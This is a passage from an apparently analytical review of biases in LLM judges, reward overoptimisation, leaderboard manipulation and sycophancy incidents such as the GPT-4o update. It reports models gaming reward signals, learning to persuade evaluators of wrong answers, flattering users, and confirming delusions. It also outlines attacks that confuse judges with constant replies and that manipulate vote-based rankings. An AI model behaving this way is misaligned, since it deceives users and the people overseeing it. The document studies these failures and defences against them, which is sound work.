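As with style control, length can be part of quality in these experiments. Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that much of the preference for length is a preference for information. They attribute a reply's win rate to two factors. "Desirability" covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic content. "Information mass" is the amount of information, which tends to grow with length. In their controlled experiments, length affected LLM judges' verdicts through information mass.

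Hosking and colleagues' human ratings fit this account fairly well. Crowdworkers preferred longer replies only until the replies became repetitive, which suggests that they didn't simply like length.

A preference for information can still lead to bad verdicts. The paragraph about Catalonia contains far more information than the reply that names the referendum, but none of it answers the question. An answer can also contain more information without being more accurate. GPT-4's preference for 100 words with several minor errors over 50 correct words could be a preference for information, but the longer answer would still mislead a user who relied on its details.

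Hu and colleagues propose AdapAlpaca, which compares each reply with a reference answer of similar length. Unlike length-controlled AlpacaEval, it needs no regression, but both methods can fail to credit a model for being thorough.

### Changing one style changes others

Most of these experiments use a language model to produce the different styles, and asking a model for one style also changes others. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 13 styles that researchers often request, including "friendly", "professional", "helpful" and "expert". They had eight models answer messages with and without a request for each style, and kept the replies at similar lengths. An LLM judge compared the styled and neutral replies on all 13 styles.

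When a model was asked for one style, the rate at which its replies beat neutral ones on another style differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points. The difference was at least 10 points for 59% of the style pairs. Practical styles such as "expert" and "informative" tended to rise together, as did social ones such as "friendly" and "empathetic", but the two groups sometimes conflicted. In everyday conversation, the largest side effect in six of the eight models was that asking for a friendly reply made it seem less professional. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to be friendly, its replies beat the neutral ones on professionalism only 37.6% of the time.

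Some of these side effects may come from the judge. If it tends to rate warmth as unprofessional, a warmer reply will lose on professionalism even if nothing else has changed. Either way, a researcher who asks for warmer replies and finds that users trust them less can't be sure that warmth was the cause. Cho and colleagues tried four ways of undoing the side effects, including further training, but these often weakened the style they had asked for.

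Many bias tests also change both replies. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds invented citations to wrong answers and degrades the correct ones, and JudgeBiasBench similarly removes a feature from the better reply. This makes a bias easier to detect, but the contrast is larger than users would normally see, and the judge may be right to mark down a correct answer that has been made worse. Filtering helps, but a language model used as the filter may miss the same problems as the judge.

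### How often style and substance conflict

Pairs in which style and substance conflict are far more common in these tests than in ordinary use. LLMBar searched for such pairs and discarded the easy ones, and a third of the pairings in *RM-Bench* are designed to be hard. So an accuracy of 73% on such pairs doesn't mean a judge gets 27% of ordinary comparisons wrong.

As a rough estimate from the LLMBar results, GPT-4 with the simple prompt would be right 92.5% of the time if 5% of comparisons resembled the adversarial pairs and the rest resembled the natural ones, and 83.3% of the time if half were adversarial. None of these experiments measures the real share of adversarial comparisons, which must vary with the models and the requests. Comparing two models of similar ability is probably harder than comparing a strong model with a weak one, because style is more likely to decide the verdict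 when the replies are about equally good.

The share can also grow when developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, because the training rewards whatever the judge overrates, including attractive but wrong replies.

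## Optimisation experiments: what happens when a proxy becomes the target

A judge that overrates long or confident replies does limited harm if developers use it only to compare finished models. It can do more harm if they use it to pick the highest-scoring of several replies from a model, or to train the model to earn higher scores.

### The mathematics of selection

Choosing the best of several replies is simple enough to work out exactly. Suppose a judge's score has two parts:

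score = quality + style bonus

The two parts vary independently from reply to reply, and each follows a normal curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes LLM judges with a similar formula, in which the bonus covers biases such as verbosity and sycophancy.)

A model writes 16 replies, and the judge picks the one with the highest score. The highest of 16 draws from a normal curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Variances of independent quantities add, so the score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The winning score is therefore about 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.5 units, above average.

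Only half of that gain is quality. The general rule, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives for normal curves, is

quality gain = score gain × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of bonus)

If quality and the bonus have equal variance, quality rises by about 1.25 units. If the bonus has three times the variance of quality, the score rises by 3.5 units but quality rises by only 0.9.

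A judge that scored quality alone would have picked a reply 1.77 units better than average. So the bonus removes about 30% of the possible improvement and makes the rest look twice as large as it is. This is a fairly mild form of Goodhart's law, because quality still improves as the judge chooses from more replies.

A judge's bias affects selection only if it varies among the replies being compared. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, adding the same bonus to every score leaves the order unchanged.

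### Rare, very large bonuses

The mild result depends on the bonuses following a normal curve, which makes extreme ones very rare. Suppose instead that one reply in 1,000 contains something that adds another 20 points to the judge's score, whatever the reply's quality. The table gives the average gains in both cases.

| Replies to choose from | Score gain, normal bonus | Quality gain, normal bonus | Score gain, with rare large bonuses | Quality gain, with rare large bonuses |
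|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.8 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.77 | 5.1 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.29 | 14.6 | 0.97 |

With 16 replies the change hardly matters, because there is less than a 2% chance that any of them has the extra 20 points. With 1,000 replies the chance is 63%, and when a reply has the extra points, the judge picks it whether it is good or bad. As the number of replies grows, quality rises and then falls, but the score goes up faster than before, so someone who watched only the score would think the last step was the most successful.

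In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general result about heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare only slowly. If the judge's errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns average quality to its starting level. If the errors are independent of quality and have light enough tails, average quality keeps growing, provided quality has no upper limit.

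Preference training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, but this doesn't rule out high reward without any gain in helpfulness. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can earn a huge average reward by very rarely giving a vastly overrated reply and otherwise behaving as before. The penalty is then almost zero because the model has hardly changed.

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring, but light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too. The reassuring half of their theory also requires errors to be independent of quality, which they think is probably not true of real errors.

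### Reward overoptimisation

The best-known measurements of this effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 OpenAI study that used GPT-3 models. Asking people to judge every reply would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised a chat model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

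The proxy scores kept rising. The gold scores rose at first and then fell. The team fitted them with two formulas, one for choosing the best of n replies and one for reinforcement learning:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d measures how far the model's replies have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α describes the early gains and β the losses that build up later. In the first formula, the gold score peaks when d is α/(2β), and at twice that distance all the gains are gone. The team fitted this formula to selections from up to 1,000 replies and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

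Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger chat model started out better but was about as prone to overoptimisation as a smaller one.

The team's main explanation for the fall in the gold score is that optimisation produces replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with them the gold score would have risen throughout. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion by reversing a proxy's ranking of only the best or only the worst replies. Mistakes about the best replies caused most of the harm, because strong optimisation selects those replies.

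The main weakness of the 2022 design is that the gold model was trained on people's preferences. If labelers liked confident errors, the gold model would score those errors higher, and an increase in them would look like an improvement. The curves show what happens when a proxy diverges from perceived helpfulness, and task success could have peaked before the gold score did.

Later work has extended the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, newer proxies and prompts from Arena. They found that the gain in gold score is roughly proportional to

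√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. The gain stops growing once K passes roughly log M, and beyond that a developer risks overoptimisation. More data raises this ceiling very slowly. By the formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 41%.

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports similar declines with direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes theoretical work in which the true reward, instead of rising and then falling, can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to quality.

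*Better Call Reward* (2026) tested a legal model on 320 questions before and after reinforcement learning on a proxy reward. After training, its replies were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, but its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 earlier errors. The paper calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", so part of the loss presumably came from declining to commit to an answer.

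### Length gains in preference training

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the improvement from preference training came from longer replies. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets and sorted the replies from before and after training into groups of similar length. If training improves replies in ways other than length, the reward should also rise within each group.

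They then ran the same training with the reward model replaced by a formula that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

LLM judges compared the replies from both kinds of training with those of the starting model.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after standard training | Share of reward gain not explained by length | Win rate, standard training | Win rate, length-only reward |
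|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On these tests, a reward model trained on thousands of preferences did no better than a reward based only on length. The LLM judges' own bias towards longer replies, which Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, can't fully explain this result. On WebGPT, training with the length-only reward produced replies averaging 118 tokens, which won 56% of comparisons. Choosing the longest of eight replies from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%, so training for length had evidently changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged repetition and padding, so the model had to become more descriptive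 to write longer replies.

As with style control, some of the gain attributed to length under the first measure may come from more complete answers, so the 2% figure for WebGPT doesn't mean that 98% of the gain was padding.

Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to stop replies from growing longer during training. Replies still ended up longer than the starting model's, and rewards were always lower than with standard training. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average reply from 230 tokens to 128, but the shorter replies still won 49% of the judges' comparisons with the longer ones. Penalising length directly worked less well. Training failed on two datasets, and on the third the replies won only 44% of comparisons with those from standard training.

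The reward models seemed to be the main cause. When the team balanced the WebGPT data so that longer replies had no advantage, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Much of what it had learned about people's preferences was that they favoured longer replies. Another change to the reward model's training halved its correlation with length without reducing accuracy, so the dependence was at least partly avoidable.

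### Training for approval

The studies so far used models as judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training a model for human approval makes people worse at spotting its errors.

In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a story and argued for its answer. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge whether the answer was right and could consult a passage of about 5,000 tokens. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. The team trained 7-billion-parameter models on rewards meant to resemble such judgments. For the questions, they used one reward model based on Arena votes and another based on people's verdicts on similar arguments. Programs earned the reward if they passed the two easiest tests.

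| Task and reward | Change in approval rate | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. Some of the trained models' arguments quoted evidence that wasn't in the story. The trained models' programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests the students wrote, while still failing on other inputs.

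In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to the experiment. They inspected the code and found that, during training, the software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never saw the stories, so they could not tell whether an answer was correct. These faults left the model no way to learn to answer correctly, and it could only learn to argue more convincingly. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

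Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena-based reward, a newer Llama model and full access to the stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they again shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model, keeping their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. Wen's team told them that the limited information was intentional, because real evaluators don't have full information either, but the paper doesn't mention this.

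The human results still hold for those particular models, since people with limited time approved many more of their wrong answers after training than before it. But the objection undermines the claim that ordinary preference training produces this effect. The experiment better supports a narrower claim, that training for approval can teach persuasion when the judge can't tell whether an answer is right. This condition isn't unusual, as a voter who doesn't know the capital of Australia is in much the same position as a reward model that wasn't given the story.

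### Training for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) changed the style directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They asked GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

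In the main analysis, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11 points when the user's question included a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

Further training of any kind can damage a model, so the team trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the test conditions.

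The warm replies were about 16% shorter, so the team also checked whether length explained the increase in errors. After they adjusted for length, the increase was still 7.0 points. On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8B scored lower on knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have concluded that the new style was harmless.

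This is the best evidence in this section that a change of style can reduce task success, but it doesn't show that warmth itself is the cause. The warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways, such as how readily they contradicted the user. GPT-4o may also have softened some corrections as it rewrote them, and the team checked a sample of only 50 by hand. Asking for warmth in the prompt, with no training, had weaker and less consistent effects. The authors don't claim that every method of making a model warm makes it less accurate, and suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement.

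The models in this experiment imitated a warm style rather than optimising a score. The experiment is still relevant to Goodhart's law because votes and ratings can reward warmth, so a developer who trains for them may get the same side effect without aiming for warmth.

### Defences during training

The most common defence is to penalise the model for drifting from its original version. In the 2022 OpenAI experiments, this penalty acted much like stopping training early. The run ended at an earlier point on the curve, but the gold score was no better for a given amount of change. The team warned that this result could depend on their settings.

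As the model changes, developers can also collect fresh preferences on its new kinds of reply and retrain the proxy on them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, but with smaller gains each round.

Another defence is to combine several reward models, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why this helps. In the selection example, if four judges have independent style bonuses, averaging their scores cuts the variance of the bonus to a quarter, and the top-scoring of 16 replies is then 1.58 units better than average instead of 1.25. But if all four judges reward length equally, averaging doesn't help. The controlled experiments found a preference for length or formatting in many different judges, so the real benefit is probably smaller than in the independent case.

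Some newer training methods have an LLM judge mark replies against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Models can game these methods too. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites findings that models learn to satisfy a rubric's literal wording while their replies get worse overall. It proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the list varies during training.

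A developer can at least detect the problem by scoring replies with a judge that wasn't used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three leading models from different companies and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. Each model agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. But the panel uses the same rubric as the training judge, so it can't show that the rubric rewards the wrong things.

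### Constant replies that beat real ones

In all these experiments, the gaming was a by-product of training, but people can also game a metric on purpose. They may add length or formatting to suit the judge's taste, in which case the judge still reads and compares the replies. Other attacks interfere with the judging itself or with the way a ranking adds up votes.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models", which give the same reply to every request. A person would never prefer such a reply to a real answer, yet the most successful null model scored 86.5% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, where the best verified real model had 57.5%. The same null model also scored 83.0 on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

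The successful constant replies made the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, mix up its instructions with the answers it was supposed to compare. Constant replies that only praised themselves or asked for a high mark won less than 1% of comparisons. The result is therefore evidence of a security flaw, but little evidence of whether the judge overrates style.

Correcting for length raised the constant reply's win rate by almost ten points, from 76.9%, because the reply was short. Two other defences also failed. Keeping the exact wording of the judge's prompt secret didn't help much, since a reply developed on reworded versions still scored 92% with a small Llama model as the judge. A filter for improbable text missed an earlier version of the attack that scored 76.8%.

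These judges are old, and the figures don't show how current ones would perform. Anyone who read a few of the replies would have noticed the fraud at once, so occasional human checks are a good defence against attacks this crude. The authors warn that someone could add a similar attack to ordinary answers, where it would be harder to notice.

### Gaming the vote count

A public ranking can be wrong even if every reply is ordinary and most voters are honest. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated three kinds of manipulation on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. None of these manipulations makes the favored model's replies better or more attractive.

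| Manipulation | Largest rise in rank |
|---|---|
| Casting insincere votes | 20 places (15 with a cheaper method) |
| Entering extra models that disadvantage rivals | 15 places |
| Choosing prompts that suit the favored model | 15 places |
| Extra models and chosen prompts together | 45 places |

These are the largest effects for any model. In the combined attack, only nine models rose by more than ten places. When the team only entered extra models, models typically rose one to seven places.

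The weakness comes from how the Bradley–Terry model combines votes. Fleisig and colleagues build on earlier work showing that it behaves like the Borda count, an election method in which a candidate gets points for every rival ranked below it. A model's position therefore depends on its results against the whole field. Suppose model B beats model A in 60% of comparisons and a weaker model C in 70%, while A beats C in 80%. B's average win rate is 65% and A's is 60%. If the field instead contains three models identical to C, the averages become 67.5% for B and 70% for A, so A moves ahead of B even though the win rate for each pair is unchanged.

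The simulations allowed up to 10,000 manipulated votes or prompts, about a tenth of the dataset, but a rise of two or three places often needed less than 2%. The number required grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. A tenth of the 9.2 million votes behind Arena's November ranking would be about 920,000. Rankings for particular subjects, with fewer votes, are easier to manipulate. The researchers did not test this on a live site, and the results for insincere voting assume that the attacker can tell which models wrote the anonymous replies.

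Style control doesn't protect against this, because the replies aren't unusual. The team mainly proposes giving more weight to wins by models that do well overall and less to wins by weak ones. In their tests with this weighting, entering extra models produced a rise of at most 8 places, down from 15. The average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the change limits extreme cases but leaves small manipulations about as easy as before. It also alters the ranking when nobody is cheating.

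The researchers suggest countering insincere votes with verified accounts and checks for people whose votes always help the same model. Carefully chosen prompts are harder to police because the votes on them can be honest. A site could group similar prompts and give each group equal weight, but someone would have to choose the groups, and the researchers found that attackers could exploit many different groupings.

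## Cases from industry: leaderboards and user feedback

Fleisig and colleagues manipulated a copy of Arena's votes, and most of the training experiments used small models. Companies compete on the real ranking, train models that hundreds of millions of people use, and can gain or lose a great deal of money depending on the results. Their cases show what happens to proxy metrics under commercial pressure, but are weaker evidence about causes than the experiments, because a company usually changes several things at once and chooses what to disclose.

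### Llama 4 on Arena

In April 2025 Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, said that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena (now Arena). That score ranked Maverick second, but Meta released a different version for download.

Meta had disclosed part of this by using the word "experimental" in the announcement and in the entry's name, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. As heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, but Meta did not say the results didn't apply to the freely available model.

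LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. In these, the experimental version consistently wrote long, heavily formatted replies with frequent emojis, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder cautions that the gaps between scores were often marginal and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so 32nd place doesn't mean the model was poor.

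Tuning for voters' tastes is the obvious explanation for a thirty-place gap between two versions of one model. Length and formatting probably explain only part of the gap, since style control lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth. The rest could come from features the correction did not measure, such as enthusiasm, or from better answers. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed without knowing how Meta trained the two versions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and attributed the uneven quality users reported to unfinished implementations. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported.

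Arena has since tightened its rules. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allows a model into the ranking shortly before its public release only if the developer confirms in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The policy also lets developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before a conversation), which can change the model's tone. An undated version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, does not include that permission.

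These rules help ensure that users get the model voters liked. But a developer can still train a model to please voters, release it and keep its rank.

### Private testing

A company can learn what voters like by testing several versions of a model in private. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited data from about two million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025. Arena did not publish the scores of private versions, so a company could test many and release whichever did best. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the same ranking.

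Picking the highest-scoring version of a model can raise its score for two reasons. A score based on a limited number of votes is partly luck, and the highest of several scores is more likely to be a lucky one. Voters may also actually prefer that version.

To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlapped in both cases. The team also simulated testing more versions, but the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20, which are hard to reconcile.

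In a published reply, Arena pointed out that the scores of the identical copies agreed within their margins of error, and that the size of the simulated gain depended on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

The disagreement is largely about how much the versions' scores vary. On average, the best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.25. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, a lot for variants of one model. Arena's gain of 11 points from 50 tests implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, roughly what luck alone would produce with 3,000 votes.

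Arena's estimate assumes that model versions are equally capable. The researchers consider this unrealistic, The Decoder reports, because versions often differ. Arena doesn't regard such differences as a problem, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

Collecting new votes on the version chosen in private tests corrects for a lucky score, but not for a real difference in appeal. Users benefit from the private tests if the chosen version solves more problems, but if it is only more flattering, new voters with the same tastes will still prefer it. Choosing the best of several models creates the same selection problem as choosing the best of several replies.

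### Unequal access and training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues also argued that Arena's practices favoured large companies. The table gives their other main criticisms and Arena's replies.

| Criticism | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| An unstated policy let a few companies test many versions in private. | The policy has been public since March 2024. Any developer can test several versions, and large companies submit more because they build more. |
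| Fully open-source models received only 8.9% of the data. | Open models of all kinds account for 40.9%. |
| A model from Google or OpenAI could appear in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. | Arena shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users. |
| Arena stopped showing 205 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. | Arena will mark retired models clearly. |
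| Training on Arena data can improve performance by 112%. | The experiment used 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, with no human votes. |

Some of these disagreements are smaller than they look. Singh and colleagues report that open-weight models received 29.7% of the data, but they count fully open-source models separately. Together the two groups received 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple versions privately, so a small company could easily have missed this before. Arena also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere entered its private models in the main arena for their study and had never done so before.

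Access to the data matters partly because users repeat prompts. Of the December 2024 prompts that Arena sent to Cohere, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January 2025. A developer that serves its own model to Arena sees every prompt the model receives, while one whose model runs on another company's servers may have to request a 20% sample.

To estimate how much such data help, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. GPT-4o then compared each model's replies with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The team also ran the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

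| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The 112% in the table of criticisms is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena is right that this isn't a gain in its own ranking. ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with Arena's (98.6%), but training on Arena data could weaken that correlation by teaching a model to produce what ArenaHard's judge rates highly.

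It is also unclear whether the gain is a case of gaming. Real users' requests are sensible training data for an assistant, and there was little reason to expect training on them to improve a model's score on a knowledge test. The judge may have preferred the later replies because they did more of what users asked, because their style was more attractive, or both. A program that checked whether replies to the same prompts met the stated constraints could have helped to distinguish these explanations.

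Arena adopted some of the proposals from Singh and colleagues. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models in June 2025, and the 2026 policy marks the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Waiting for new votes only addresses scores that were high by luck. The researchers also wanted Arena to publish every private score and suggested a limit of three private versions per company at a time. The 2026 policy still allows several private versions, with no fixed limit, and Arena shares those results only with the developer.

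### Arena's business

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. In September 2025 it started selling AI Evaluations, a service that analyzes models' performance in detail for AI developers and other businesses, using feedback from Arena's community. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay by usage, so this income is less secure than subscription income. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, up from $1.7 billion in January.

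Arena therefore earns money from some of the companies it ranks. Arena's *$100M in eight months* describes the platform as "free and independent", and none of these reports alleges that payment affects a model's rank. Arena still has a conflict of interest, and outsiders' best protection is to recalculate the ranking themselves. In its mid-2025 policy, Arena promised to share all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025. Its April 2026 policy says only that it releases "a fraction of the data collected", which may still include all the votes but no longer explicitly commits Arena to sharing them.

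The paid service could also strengthen the incentive to train models to win votes. A developer that learns where its model loses can fix real faults and also find out which style voters prefer.

In October 2026, Arena added an alignment ranking, which measures whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Votes may not reflect these behaviours. IT之家 reports that several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary list and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

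### The GPT-4o update

User ratings from inside a product can feed directly into training. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thought the ratings had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

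OpenAI's tests before release produced conflicting evidence. The model generally did well on the company's standard evaluations, and people seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare the results. But some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model on the basis of the favourable evaluations and A/B tests despite the testers' concerns.

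The A/B tests were a poor check on this fault because they relied partly on the same signal as the new reward. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Users who reward agreement when their ratings are used for training will probably reward it again in a test. The experts had a better chance of noticing a reply that was pleasant but bad for the user, because they were supposed to judge whether replies felt helpful and respectful and fitted OpenAI's written principles.

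After two days of watching usage and feedback, OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The fuller account a few days later committed it to several changes:

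- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process.
- Problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception could block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would go first to users who had volunteered to try them.

OpenAI still described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as often useful, and it did not promise to stop using them as a reward. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI also kept personality as a product goal. The update had been meant to make ChatGPT's default personality feel more intuitive, and OpenAI responded partly by planning to let users choose among several personalities.

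These accounts are unusually candid, but they are weak evidence of how much the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once and reported no test that removed only that reward. Its explanation is plausible because it fits the laboratory findings on training for approval.

### How users rated disempowering conversations

Anthropic has examined ratings of its own model, Claude, on a much larger scale. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgments with the model's, or lead them to act against their own values. In some, Claude told users that their suspicions of being watched or persecuted were "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word.

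Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

To find out how users felt about such conversations, the team used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds more often than average. The pattern held across subjects.

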